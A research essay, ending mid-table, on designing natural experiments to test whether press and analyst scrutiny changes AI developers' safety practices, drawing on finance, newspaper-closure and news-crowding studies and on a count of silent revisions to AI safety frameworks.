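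A researcher studying the effect of a newspaper closure needs a measure of safety practice that companies aren't responding to. Published scores may be meant to change behaviour, as they were for auditors of facial-recognition systems. The researcher could instead choose indicators, have every developer scored from archived documents by people who don't know which developers were treated, and publish nothing until the study is over. Archives also allow scoring for years before either index existed. This helps because the AI Safety Index had only four editions between November 2024 and July 2026, too few to show convincingly that two groups of companies were moving in parallel.

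### Facts that stay in the archive

Some facts, such as whether a developer published a safety report on the day it released a model, are equally easy to check for closely watched and obscure developers. A researcher can find both dates in web archives, even if no journalist noticed at the time, and each release provides a new observation. Counting the days of delay is better than recording a yes or no, because it distinguishes a report that was a day late from one that took weeks, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researcher has to define "release" in advance, since a company could call a widely available model a preview. An empty report published on time would still get the best score, because the measure covers only timing.

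Safety frameworks leave a similar trail because old versions survive. Zhu used them to calculate a silent revision rate, the share of important changes that a developer makes to its framework without identifying them in its own account of the revision. The account might be a list of changes or a blog post. The study collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, except for three versions that it could not retrieve, and traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The coding had three steps:

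1. Match each commitment in the old version to the new one, and label it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or newly added.
2. Count a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result.
3. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general type but not what changed, it is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

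Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The strict version of the rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 69% and 26% to 35%. One Google DeepMind threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, used to give a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The revised threshold refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version left only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this change in its twelve-item list of changes.

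Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them (230 of 306). That share leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall. Including the new commitments lowers it to just under half. The coding rules also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding these only lowers the 75% to 70%. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

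### How far to trust the silent revision rate

The rate depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If the coder splits one promise into three, a change announced only vaguely counts as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anthropic's Claude also did the first round of coding under the author's instructions, and Claude models did all the independent checks. The author was the only human coder and had also written the rules. Two other Claude models largely agreed with the final codes about what had changed, but agreed less about whether the developer had announced it. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether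 a change was announced or only partly announced. The lenient rate doesn't depend on that distinction, so it is more reliable than the strict one. Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, which is another reason to have people recode a sample.

The headline rates also leave out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text. Zhu assigns these a rate of zero because the mark-up shows every change, so including them would lower the overall figure. Without similar figures for other industries, we can't say whether 64% is unusually high.

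The main advantage for a study of scrutiny is that the old documents stay the same however many people read them. The main drawback is that the rate measures candour about promises, which a developer can improve without testing anything. A developer could cut its rate to zero by publishing a mark-up, even while weakening every commitment in the document. If it publishes no account at all, as xAI has done, the rate is undefined. A researcher should therefore separately track whether commitments get stronger or weaker, and decide beforehand how to treat a missing account.

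### Choosing an outcome

A good outcome should meet four criteria:

- It reflects what the developer did, or at least something that is difficult to fake without doing it.
- The researcher is equally likely to observe it with or without the extra scrutiny.
- It is available for every developer in the study, several times before and after the change in scrutiny.
- Its definition stays the same throughout.

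Days spent testing a model, the share of known faults fixed before the next release, and how often releases are delayed would all meet the first criterion. They usually fail the second because outsiders learn about them through leaks, interviews and voluntary reports. They would be the best available outcomes if a regulator or an evaluator with employee-level access recorded them the same way for every developer.

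Until then, this is a reasonable order of preference:

| Rank | Outcome | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faults found by the same tests, with equal effort, in models from before and after the change | Every release | Old models may no longer be available |
| 2 | Whether an outside evaluator tested the model before release, confirmed by the evaluator | Every release | Unsuitable if the change in scrutiny concerns evaluators' access |
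| 3 | Days between a model's release and its safety report | Every release | A punctual report can be empty |
| 4 | Share of changed framework commitments that become weaker | Every revision | Revisions are rare, and promises may not match practice |
| 5 | Silent revision rate, lenient version | Every revision with an account | A developer can reduce it by publishing a mark-up |

Only the first outcome on the list comes from testing the models themselves, so it is worth the extra effort. The third is easy enough to collect in every study.

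Raw incident counts and overall index grades are too sensitive to scrutiny to be on the list. Incident databases are still useful for checking whether scrutiny changed. If a newspaper closes its technology desk and the number of news reports per incident at the developers it covered stays the same, other outlets have probably replaced its coverage, and there may be no coverage shock to study.

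## How a coverage shock works: firms that lost their financial analysts

The best-developed studies of coverage shocks come from finance. Brokerages, which trade shares for investors, employ analysts to follow listed companies. An analyst forecasts a company's profits, recommends buying or selling its shares, and questions its managers on conference calls. When two brokerages merge, the new firm often has two analysts following the same company, and it dismisses one of them. The company then loses an analyst for a reason unrelated to its conduct.

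### From a merger to an estimate

Hong and Kacperczyk (2008), in *Competition and Bias*, introduced this design to answer a question about the analysts themselves. Analysts' profit forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because their employers want investment-banking business from the companies they follow. The study asked whether analysts become more optimistic when they have fewer rivals. It had five steps:

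1. Identify the events. From a database of 32,600 mergers of financial institutions, the researchers kept 15 between 1980 and 2005 in which both brokerages had followed at least two of the same companies.
2. Define the treated companies, which were those that both brokerages had followed. When Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, for example, Paine Webber followed 659 companies, Kidder followed 545, and 234 were on both lists.
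3. Match them with comparison companies. The researchers sorted companies into 27 groups by size, by market value relative to book value and by recent share returns. They compared each treated company with the untreated ones in its group.
4. Confirm that coverage fell. Treated companies had about 21 analysts on average and lost about one, relative to the comparison companies.
5. Compare outcomes in the year before the merger and the year after, using difference-in-differences.

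The Kidder sale is useful as a natural experiment because neither the sale nor the analysts' job losses depended on how the 234 companies behaved. Kidder's owner, General Electric, wanted to sell it after a scandal over its government-bond trading, and only nine of Kidder's 51 analysts kept their jobs.

After treated companies lost an analyst, forecasts for them were too high by an extra 0.17% of the share price, on top of an average of about 2.8%. An ordinary regression, which compares companies with many and few analysts, had put the effect at 0.02% to 0.06% per analyst, so the natural experiment's estimate was three to eight times as large. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the difference to selection bias. Analysts prefer to follow companies they feel optimistic about, so companies with many analysts attract more optimistic forecasts, and the regression understates the benefit of competition.

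Leaving out forecasts by the merging brokerages' own analysts barely changed the result, so analysts elsewhere had become more optimistic too. A company that loses an analyst may therefore also get less rigorous scrutiny from those who remain.

Brokerage closures are simpler to use than mergers because every company the brokerage followed loses an analyst. *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2012) developed this version of the method. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper found that most of the closures were for reasons of business strategy, and that the affected companies' shares fell by an average of 1.12% on the day.

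### Checking that scrutiny fell

A brokerage can close without the companies it followed losing analyst coverage. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, Barclays took over its entire US research department, because Barclays had no US share business of its own. Chen and colleagues therefore left Lehman out of their list of events. Dismissed analysts may also find new jobs and keep following the same companies.

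Researchers check for this by running difference-in-differences with the number of analysts as the outcome, which economists call the first stage. Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, studied 13 mergers between 1994 and 2005 and found that treated companies lost 1.12 analysts relative to the others. They ran the same check on companies that only one of the merging brokerages had followed, where the new firm had no duplicate analyst to dismiss. These companies lost only 0.07 of an analyst on average, and their financial reporting hardly changed. If mergers affected companies in some way other than through lost coverage, the effect would probably have shown up in this group.

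Researchers also need the first stage to interpret the size of an effect, because they divide the change in the outcome by the change in scrutiny, as in the example of the evaluator that drew lots. A shock that barely reduces scrutiny is therefore of little use, even if its cause is random.

### What companies did with fewer analysts

Irani and Oesch studied how honestly companies report their profits. Reported profit differs from cash received because of adjustments called accruals, such as counting a sale before the customer pays. Managers have some discretion over accruals and can use them to disguise a bad year. The researchers used data from other companies in the same industry to predict each company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its buildings and equipment. They then measured how far its actual accruals were from the prediction.

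After a company lost an analyst, this gap grew by about 2.5% of the company's assets, or 12% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ). There was no effect when the analysis shifted each merger's date a year earlier or later. The gap reflects only one way of manipulating earnings, and managers can switch to others.

Ordinary regressions gave estimates of 0.04% to 0.16% of assets per analyst, less than a tenth as large. The paper is inconsistent about whether those estimates link more analysts to better or worse reporting, so only the sizes can be compared.

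Chen and colleagues studied how managers treat shareholders, using 46 closures and mergers that affected 1,340 companies between 2000 and 2010. After a company lost an analyst, its chief executive's pay rose by about 11% relative to matched companies. Investors reacted worse to its acquisitions, with share returns around the announcement 1.3 percentage points lower. They also valued an extra dollar of the company's cash at 33 cents less than before, a fall of about a sixth, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it.

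The effects on pay and acquisitions were larger when the lost analyst had been more critical of the company than average, or had worked for an independent research firm. These subgroups are fairly small, but the results fit the media models' prediction that accurate scrutiny matters more than the amount of coverage. They also suggest that counting watchers is a crude way to measure scrutiny.

The study most relevant to safety is about pollution, which mainly harms people outside the company. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) matched 303 cases of a company losing an analyst with similar companies that had not. Its outcome is toxic emissions, which large US plants in certain industries must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether or not any analyst follows the parent company. This makes the outcome much less vulnerable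 to the detection effect than a count of news stories would be.

Emissions rose by about 43% relative to the comparison companies (0.361 on a logarithmic scale). The rise was concentrated among companies that had polluted little to begin with, so the extra tonnage may be small. EPA enforcement actions against the treated companies also rose by 7.3%.

Analysts seemed to matter more where regulators were further away. Among companies whose plants were on average more than about 100 miles from the responsible EPA office, the effect was 0.575, compared with 0.310 for those closer. This supports another prediction from the media models, that losing a watcher does more damage where no effective regulator supervises the company. Similarly, Irani and Oesch found that reporting got worse where managers were well protected from their shareholders, for example by rules that make takeovers difficult,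 but not where shareholders had more power.

It is less clear how analysts restrain pollution. Jing and colleagues searched 1,995 conference-call transcripts and found that analysts asked about the environment in only 134. Companies that lost an analyst became less likely to get such a question, but the questions were so rare that they can hardly explain the whole effect. These companies also spent less on environmental protection, filed fewer green patents and became less likely to link executives' pay to environmental goals.

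### Why social-responsibility scores rose

Adhikari (2016), in *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility*, used the same kind of event and found nearly the opposite. The study compared 278 matched pairs of companies on a commercial rating that subtracts a company's "concerns" from its "strengths" in four areas: community, diversity, environment and human rights. Companies that lost an analyst improved by 0.330 points and the comparison companies improved by 0.098, so the effect was 0.232 points, or about 12% of a standard deviation.

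Adhikari interprets this as evidence that managers spend shareholders' money on good works and that analysts discourage this spending. The effect was larger at companies with plenty of cash, which supports this interpretation. Some analysts interviewed for a 2004 United Nations report also doubted that most social and environmental issues mattered to business.

The findings probably conflict partly because they use different measures. A company can earn a "strength" in the rating for an environmental programme while its plants emit more toxic chemicals, and three of the rating's four areas have nothing to do with emissions. Jing and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation of only −0.17 between companies' toxic pollution and the environmental part of the rating.

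Both results could also follow from analysts' concern for profits. Pollution can lead to fines and lawsuits, whereas a donation to a local charity may only cost money. Analysts who care about shareholders would discourage both pollution and donations, and managers would do more of both when an analyst left. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why companies with more analysts also tended to have lower environmental scores in Adhikari's ordinary regressions.

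A detection effect is also possible, because raters will find more strengths to count if companies publish more about themselves after losing an analyst. Neither study tests this. A next step would be to measure both emissions and ratings at the same companies after the same brokerage exits.

If the explanation based on profits is right, watchers improve the conduct they care about and may worsen the rest. A financial reporter who mostly asks an AI developer about revenue and launch dates could encourage the developer to cut testing short. Researchers should therefore record what each lost watcher investigated, and avoid pooling business reporters with safety reporters.

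### One analyst out of many

In most of these studies, the "dose" (the share of its scrutiny that a company loses) was small.

| Study | Analysts before | Average loss | Share lost | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Kacperczyk | 21 | 1.0 | 5% | Companies with five or fewer analysts |
| Irani and Oesch | 24 | 1.1 | 5% | Less-covered half (12 analysts on average) |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 | 1.0 | 8% | Least-covered third (5 on average) |
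| Jing and colleagues | 7 | About 1 | 15% | Least-covered third (4.5 on average) |
| Adhikari | 8 (median) | 1.0 | 13% | Less-covered half, but only after two years |

The last column makes the causal interpretation more believable, because there is no obvious reason why an unrelated event that coincided with the mergers would have the largest effect on companies with few analysts.

It also means multiplying the effect of one analyst by 20 would probably understate the effect of removing all 20. Irani and Oesch looked separately at companies that the merged brokerage stopped following altogether and found an effect about four times as large. They advise caution because the brokerage chose which companies to drop, possibly for reasons related to the companies themselves.

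The studies disagree about how long the effects last. In Irani and Oesch's data, extending the period after the merger from one year to three shrank the effect on reporting only from 2.5% of assets to 1.8%, and the companies had not regained the lost coverage. Chen and colleagues found no significant effects after three or five years, by which time most of their companies had as many analysts as before. The two results are compatible if the effect lasts as long as the loss of coverage. A researcher should therefore repeat the first-stage check for every later period. If coverage has recovered, we would expect the effect to disappear, and its disappearance doesn't show that a permanent loss would be harmless.

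Companies may also try to replace the information an analyst used to provide. *Analyst Coverage and Managers' Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Warren, 2021) found that companies that lost an analyst published more profit forecasts of their own, but these were less accurate and more optimistic. Accuracy fell more at companies that auditors and large investors monitored less. The paper also found some evidence that the decline was concentrated at companies whose managers were selling their own shares opportunistically.

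The extra forecasts partly restored investors' ability to trade the shares easily, but less so where the forecasts had got worse. Counting disclosures alone would have suggested that these companies had become more open. Similarly, an AI developer that loses a persistent reporter might publish more blog posts about safety, which could raise its transparency score even if the posts were less candid.

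### Less monitoring or more expensive capital?

Analysts also help investors judge what a company is worth. With fewer analysts, investors know less and may demand a higher return for the risk, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* (Derrien and Kecskés, 2013) tested this idea on companies that lost an analyst when brokerages closed or merged. These companies cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets and their financing by 2.0%, compared with similar companies that did not lose an analyst.

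This is a serious objection to treating the other estimates as effects of monitoring. A company short of money might postpone buying filters for its chimneys, and its emissions would rise even if its managers felt as closely watched as before. The exclusion assumption fails because losing an analyst affects the outcome through the cost of capital as well as through monitoring.

The pollution study is particularly vulnerable to this objection because both explanations predict lower environmental spending. Jing and colleagues used text-based measures of whether companies were struggling to raise money and found no sign that treated companies were struggling more. This is somewhat reassuring, but a noisy measure could miss a modest change.

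Other findings are harder to explain by expensive capital. A company that is short of money has no obvious reason to pay its chief executive 11% more. Higher social-responsibility scores also suggest that discretionary spending rose, whereas more expensive capital should have reduced it. Irani and Oesch found no decline in reporting quality at fast-growing companies or at those that had been issuing new shares. Both groups depend most on outside investors, so the decline should have been largest there if the price of capital were the main cause.

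Monitoring therefore seems the better explanation for the changes in pay and reporting, while the increase in pollution may have both causes.

The same problem could affect a study of AI developers, which need enormous sums for computing. Large investors in a privately owned developer can ask to see its accounts, so newspaper coverage probably affects its cost of capital less than analyst coverage affects a listed company's. A researcher could check by comparing fundraising and spending on computing at treated and comparison developers after the shock. If neither changed, expensive capital would be unlikely to explain a change in safety testing.

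### From thousands of companies to a dozen developers

The design carries over well to AI. If two news organisations merge and each has a reporter covering the same developer, the new owner might keep only one of those reporters. Developers that both organisations had covered would be the treatment group, and those that only one had covered would be a natural comparison group. The researcher would still have to confirm that scrutiny fell, since the dismissed reporter could join a rival or start a newsletter.

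Hong and Kacperczyk's statistical method would not work for frontier AI developers because there are too few of them. The method sorts comparison companies into 27 groups. With twelve frontier developers, at least 15 of those groups would be empty, and a treated developer would often have no match.

The effects in finance are also too small to detect in such a small industry. Apart from the increase in forecast bias, which was smaller, the main estimates were mostly between 10% and 14% of a standard deviation. Suppose that changes in developers' safety practice have a standard deviation of 1 and that losing a watcher has an effect of 0.12. With six treated and six comparison developers, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is

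√(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 0.58

An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so this one would have to be about 1.2, ten times the assumed 0.12. Detecting the assumed effect would take more than 550 developers in each group.

Finance researchers can also average over many events, which protects them from being misled by one. When Irani and Oesch analysed their 13 mergers separately, most showed worse reporting, but three showed better reporting. In one of these, First Union's purchase of EVEREN Capital in 1999, the improvement was statistically significant. About 30 companies had been covered by both brokerages. A researcher with only that merger to study would have had more treated companies than there are frontier AI developers, and would have concluded that losing an analyst improves financial reporting. Even the combined results call for caution, because many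 papers have reused the same mergers and closures.

A study of AI developers could partly make up for its small sample by looking for larger losses of scrutiny. If only two outside evaluators test a developer's models and one of them closes, the developer loses half of that scrutiny, compared with the 5% to 15% that these companies lost. The finance studies suggest that each analyst matters more when a company has few of them, so the effect could be considerably larger than 0.12. It is not known whether it could be ten times as large, because none of these studies included companies that lost half their analysts at random.

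## Using changes in journalists' attention

When a county's only daily newspaper closes, local companies lose a much larger share of their scrutiny than a company that loses one of its 20 analysts. That makes newspaper closures closer to the large shock that a study of AI developers would need. But closures are less random than brokerage mergers. Newspapers tend to close where business is bad, and bad business could lead companies to cut corners even if the newspaper had stayed open.

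### What companies did after a newspaper closed

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) studied 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. One was the *Rocky Mountain News*, a Denver paper that had exposed fraud at the telecoms company Qwest. The study took its outcomes from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies for offences ranging from unsafe workplaces to fraud. The sample covers 26,450 violations from 2000 to 2017 at 10,647 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies. The closures affected 1,357 of these facilities.

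The researchers followed each affected facility for three years before and three years after the closure. They compared it with facilities in the same state and year whose local newspapers had survived, including some that belonged to the same company. They didn't count a newspaper as closed if it merged, went weekly or moved online, because local reporting might have continued. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to the comparison facilities.

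These percentages are easy to misread. Facilities had no recorded violation in at least nine years out of ten, so the researchers added one to every count and every dollar amount before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from no violations to one adds 0.69, while going from no penalty to the median penalty of about $15,000 adds 9.6. Suppose a closure simply raised a facility's yearly chance of one typical violation by 1.5 percentage points:

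change in violations = 0.015 × 0.69 ≈ 0.010

change in penalties = 0.015 × 9.6 ≈ 0.144

These figures are close to the published 1.1% and 15.2%. Heese and colleagues infer that the violations also became more serious, but both published figures could occur even if they hadn't. A rise of 1.5 percentage points would be substantial, because only 5% to 10% of facilities had a violation in a given year.

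### Was it the newspaper or the local economy?

The most persuasive checks compare facilities within the same county. The rise was concentrated at facilities of large companies and of companies that local papers often wrote about, whereas a weak local economy should affect obscure companies too. The rise was also concentrated in counties with few newspapers, where a closure removes more of the coverage. The result held when the researchers compared only facilities of the same company in the same year, so a company-wide change of policy can't explain it. Matching each treated facility with a similar one in the same state and industry reduced the rise in penalties to about 10%.

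Another check is less convincing. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, took revenue from newspapers as it spread across the country, so Heese and colleagues used its arrival as an instrument for closures. But it raised the chance of a closure by only 0.46 percentage points, and even that effect was significant only at the 10% level. Dividing by such a small and uncertain number produces an implausibly large estimate, which, taken literally, implies that a closure multiplies penalties by about a trillion.

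The researchers also gave the newspapers random closure dates 1,000 times. The average effect of these fake closures on penalties should have been near zero, but it was −0.108, compared with +0.152 for the real dates. Perhaps some of the fake "before" periods included the years just after the real closure, when penalties were high. I would put more weight on the comparisons within counties.

### Which way the detection effect points

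A closure removes people who find violations, so the detection effect should make the estimated rise too small. Heese and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a likely lower bound. But a regulator might respond to a closure by inspecting more often, which would raise recorded violations even if conduct stayed the same. The researchers found no change in inspections by the federal workplace safety agency, and workplace safety accounts for 57% of the violations. They also found that toxic releases, which plants report themselves, rose by 18.3% at 862 facilities in their sample.

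Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, examined financial advisers around 247 newspaper closures from 2011 to 2017. They used data on about 950,000 advisers from the industry's regulator, FINRA, covering settled customer complaints, dismissals after allegations, and criminal or regulatory penalties. In an average year, 0.72% of advisers had at least one such record. After a closure, this share rose by 0.139 percentage points, or 19%, compared with advisers elsewhere. The researchers found a smaller increase of 7.7%, which is probably the better estimate, when they used a different version of the method and compared affected counties only with economically similar ones within 75 miles.

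The detection effect could go in either direction here. Clients who no longer read about dishonest advisers may complain less, which would hide misconduct. But if a newspaper had protected local advertisers by distracting its readers, its closure might help clients notice misconduct. In that case, client complaints should account for most of the rise, but cases brought by employers and regulators rose at least as much. The rise was also similar in counties near FINRA's offices and far from them, which is further evidence against this explanation.

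I am less sure about the timing. Most of the rise appeared in the year of the closure, but a settlement or final ruling usually concerns earlier conduct, so some of the early rise may reflect how clients and brokerages dealt with old cases.

The study also suggests why advisers behaved worse. Advisers with a misconduct record were normally about 25 percentage points more likely to leave their employer by the following year. After a closure, that gap shrank by about a quarter. Misconduct had become less damaging to an adviser's career, perhaps because fewer clients heard about it.

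*No News is Bad News*, by Matherly and Greenwood, uses data from 1996 to 2018 to examine how federal corruption charges, which include bribery, embezzlement and fraud, changed after 65 closures of major daily newspapers. After a closure, cases per resident rose by 7.3%, charges by 6.8% and defendants by 6.0%. Drug charges did not change significantly, so prosecutors had probably not become more aggressive in general.

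If the newspapers had been helping prosecutors find corruption, then corruption rose by more than charges did. For example, if a closure reduced the share of corruption that led to charges by 5%, a 6.8% rise in charges would mean corruption rose by about 12% (1.068 ÷ 0.95). Prosecutors told the researchers that most cases came from the FBI or other agencies, so the loss of detection may have been small.

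The timing of charges also makes this result harder to interpret. In a sample of 1,383 cases, prosecutors brought charges on average 1.75 years after the last illegal act but nine years after the first. Charges rose from the second year after a closure, so many of the schemes must have started while the newspaper was still publishing. The closure may have encouraged existing offenders to continue rather than led new people to offend. Matherly and Greenwood found no firm evidence for any particular mechanism.

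| Study | Who catches the misconduct | If a closure reduces detection | What could exaggerate the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heese and colleagues | Federal agencies | Estimate is too low | More inspections after the closure |
| Li and colleagues | Clients, employers and regulators | Estimate is too low | Newspapers had shielded advisers |
| Matherly and Greenwood | Federal investigators and prosecutors | Estimate is too low | Prosecutors became more aggressive |

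In a study of AI developers, a rise in recorded faults after reporters leave is therefore fairly good evidence of worse conduct, while a fall is hard to interpret. When new reporters arrive, only a fall in recorded faults is informative.

### Stories that bigger news crowds out

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

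Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* applies this comparison to 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters attract both reporters and relief, so comparing relief for disasters that did and didn't make the news would mislead. The paper instead uses other news as an instrument, measured by whether the Olympic Games were on and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Network broadcasts have a fixed length, so long top stories leave less time for other news.

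An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced the chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 3. If other news affected relief only by displacing coverage, then

effect of coverage on relief = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

so coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. Using both measures and more controls, the researchers estimated 68 points, with a large standard error of 25. The Olympics alone gave 110 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise the method can be even with thousands of events.

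The effect is so large because it applies only to borderline stories. An enormous earthquake will get coverage and relief even during the Olympics. The design measures the effect for disasters that networks would cover on a quiet day and ignore on a busy one, and relief officials were probably undecided about many of these. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points. An AI study of this kind would estimate the effect of minor stories about developers, not major scandals.

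Busy news could also distract the officials themselves, which would violate exclusion. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the third of disasters in each year that had the highest news pressure, and the effects were similar or larger. It is hard to see why unusually slow news would, by itself, make officials care more about a foreign disaster.

### When the watched party chooses the day

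Crowding out works for natural disasters because nobody chooses when they happen. *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, by Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studies a case in which people could choose the timing. It compares the dates of Israeli military attacks on Palestinians with the US news calendar from 2001 to 2011. According to Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, attacks took place on 53.2% of the days before major scheduled US events, such as elections, and on 38.7% of other days.

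The details suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern held only for news events that planners could predict, and only for attacks with heavy weapons, which were more likely to kill civilians. It did not hold for targeted killings, which the army regarded as too urgent to postpone. Attacks came the day before a busy news day because reports the day after an attack more often showed funerals and interviews with victims' relatives.

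Such timing invalidates the crowded-news design because events on busy days are no longer comparable with events on quiet days. A developer could likewise publish a weakened safety framework on the eve of an election. If such frameworks got little coverage and few developers reversed them, we couldn't tell whether low coverage had made reversal less likely or whether developers had chosen busy days to publish their worst decisions. Zhuravskaya also cites a British political adviser who, on the afternoon of 11 September 2001, suggested that superiors use the moment to release unwelcome news. The attacks were unpredictable, but companies can also react to such events within hours.

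A study of AI developers should therefore only include stories whose timing the developer didn't control, such as the scheduled publication of an evaluator's report. It should also use unexpected news events that began after the publication date was set.

### Two corrections at AI companies

The best-known case of press coverage changing an AI developer's conduct began on 17 May 2024, when Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The article reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. These banned criticism of the company for life, and an employee who refused to sign could lose shares already earned, as an extract posted by the programmer Willison (2024) shows. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was changing the documents and that he hadn't known about the threat to employees' shares.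 Vox followed up on 22 May with leaked company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that these suggested Altman did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to a company statement in Quartz.

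This is good evidence that coverage can speed up a correction, but weaker evidence that the correction would not have happened without it, since OpenAI said it was already changing the documents. The release of former employees is easier to attribute to the coverage, because Altman's first response was about changing the paperwork. The correction may also have increased later scrutiny by allowing former employees to talk to reporters.

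Google's late documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more ambiguous case. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a short document describing a model and its safety tests. When journalists asked about this in early April, the company said the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international promise to be open about safety testing.

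The lawmakers' letter can't have caused Google to publish documents that had already been public for four months. The journalists' questions might have, because Google published the card earlier than it had said it would, about two months before the model became generally available in June. But Google may also have finished the card sooner than it expected. Either way, the missing card is evidence about disclosure, not about whether Google tested the model any differently.

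Neither sequence can show deterrence, because when a developer avoids a fault, there is no story for journalists to publish and no reversal to observe. Looking at the company's next release doesn't solve the problem. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch in November 2025, as we would expect if the criticism had led it to publish on time. But the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models had started to apply by then, and Google may also have been returning to its usual standard after an unusually poor release. Other developers could also be a poor comparison group, because the criticism of Google may have affected their behavior too.

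### Possible shocks for AI developers

| Change in coverage | Developers affected | How to verify the change | Likeliest flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper cuts its technology staff | Those that the departing reporters covered most in the previous year | Count original articles and bylines at all outlets | Reporters take their sources to a new employer |
| A specialist outlet closes | Those that few other outlets covered | Check whether other outlets took over its subjects | The outlet supplied too little of the coverage |
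| A charity funds a reporting post | Those that the new reporter follows | Compare the newsroom's output before and after | Editors choose developers that are already in trouble |
| Unrelated news crowds out a story | Those named in the story | Count the outlets that ran it within a week | Somebody chose the date |

Newsroom cuts are the most promising natural experiment of this kind. *The Washington Post* announced in February 2026 that it was cutting about a third of its staff. A cut that broad is unlikely to be a response to how any AI developer tested its models. A researcher would first need to establish which departing journalists had covered AI companies and where they went next. The newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, also founded Amazon, which builds its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis without those two developers.

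Closures of specialist outlets are cleaner natural experiments but usually smaller ones. The technology news site Protocol, for example, closed in late 2022, before most of the outcomes a researcher would want to compare existed. Anthropic published its first safety framework about ten months later.

Funded reporting posts add scrutiny. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for fellows to report on AI at established newsrooms. A fellow's arrival doesn't create a natural experiment if the newsroom assigns the fellow to whichever developer has just had a scandal. A newsroom could solve this by randomly choosing which two developers a new reporter covers for the first year, while letting the reporter decide what to write. Editors may refuse because they would have to give up some good stories.

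The result of such a lottery could still be hard to interpret if it relied on recorded faults. Matherly and Greenwood found no significant change in corruption charges after non-profit investigative newsrooms opened. The newsrooms may have had no effect, or they may have deterred some corruption while exposing more of what remained.

The crowded-news design has one major advantage, which is that the researcher can compare hundreds of stories instead of a dozen companies. But even hundreds may be too few. Suppose that busy days cut an evaluator's report's chance of coverage from 30% to 20%, that coverage raises the chance of a fix by 20 percentage points, and that developers fix about 14% of faults overall. The difference in fixes between busy and quiet days would be

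0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The study would need roughly 4,800 reports for that difference to be twice its standard error, but the Belfer Center's team found 449. It is also hard to find an instrument that is strong and satisfies the exclusion restriction. The Olympics won't keep many AI reporters busy. A rival's major model launch will, but it may also change the developer's safety practice directly by pressuring it to release its own model.

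### Measuring press coverage

Suppose a newspaper closes its AI desk for financial reasons. The desk had published ten original articles a year about each of developers A and B, and none about C or D. An article is original if it reveals something the developer hadn't made public, so rewritten press releases and copies of another outlet's story don't count. The researcher searches the same archive of outlets for the year before the closure and the year after.

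| Original articles per year (invented) | From the desk, before | From other outlets, before | All outlets, after | Expected without the closure | Coverage lost |
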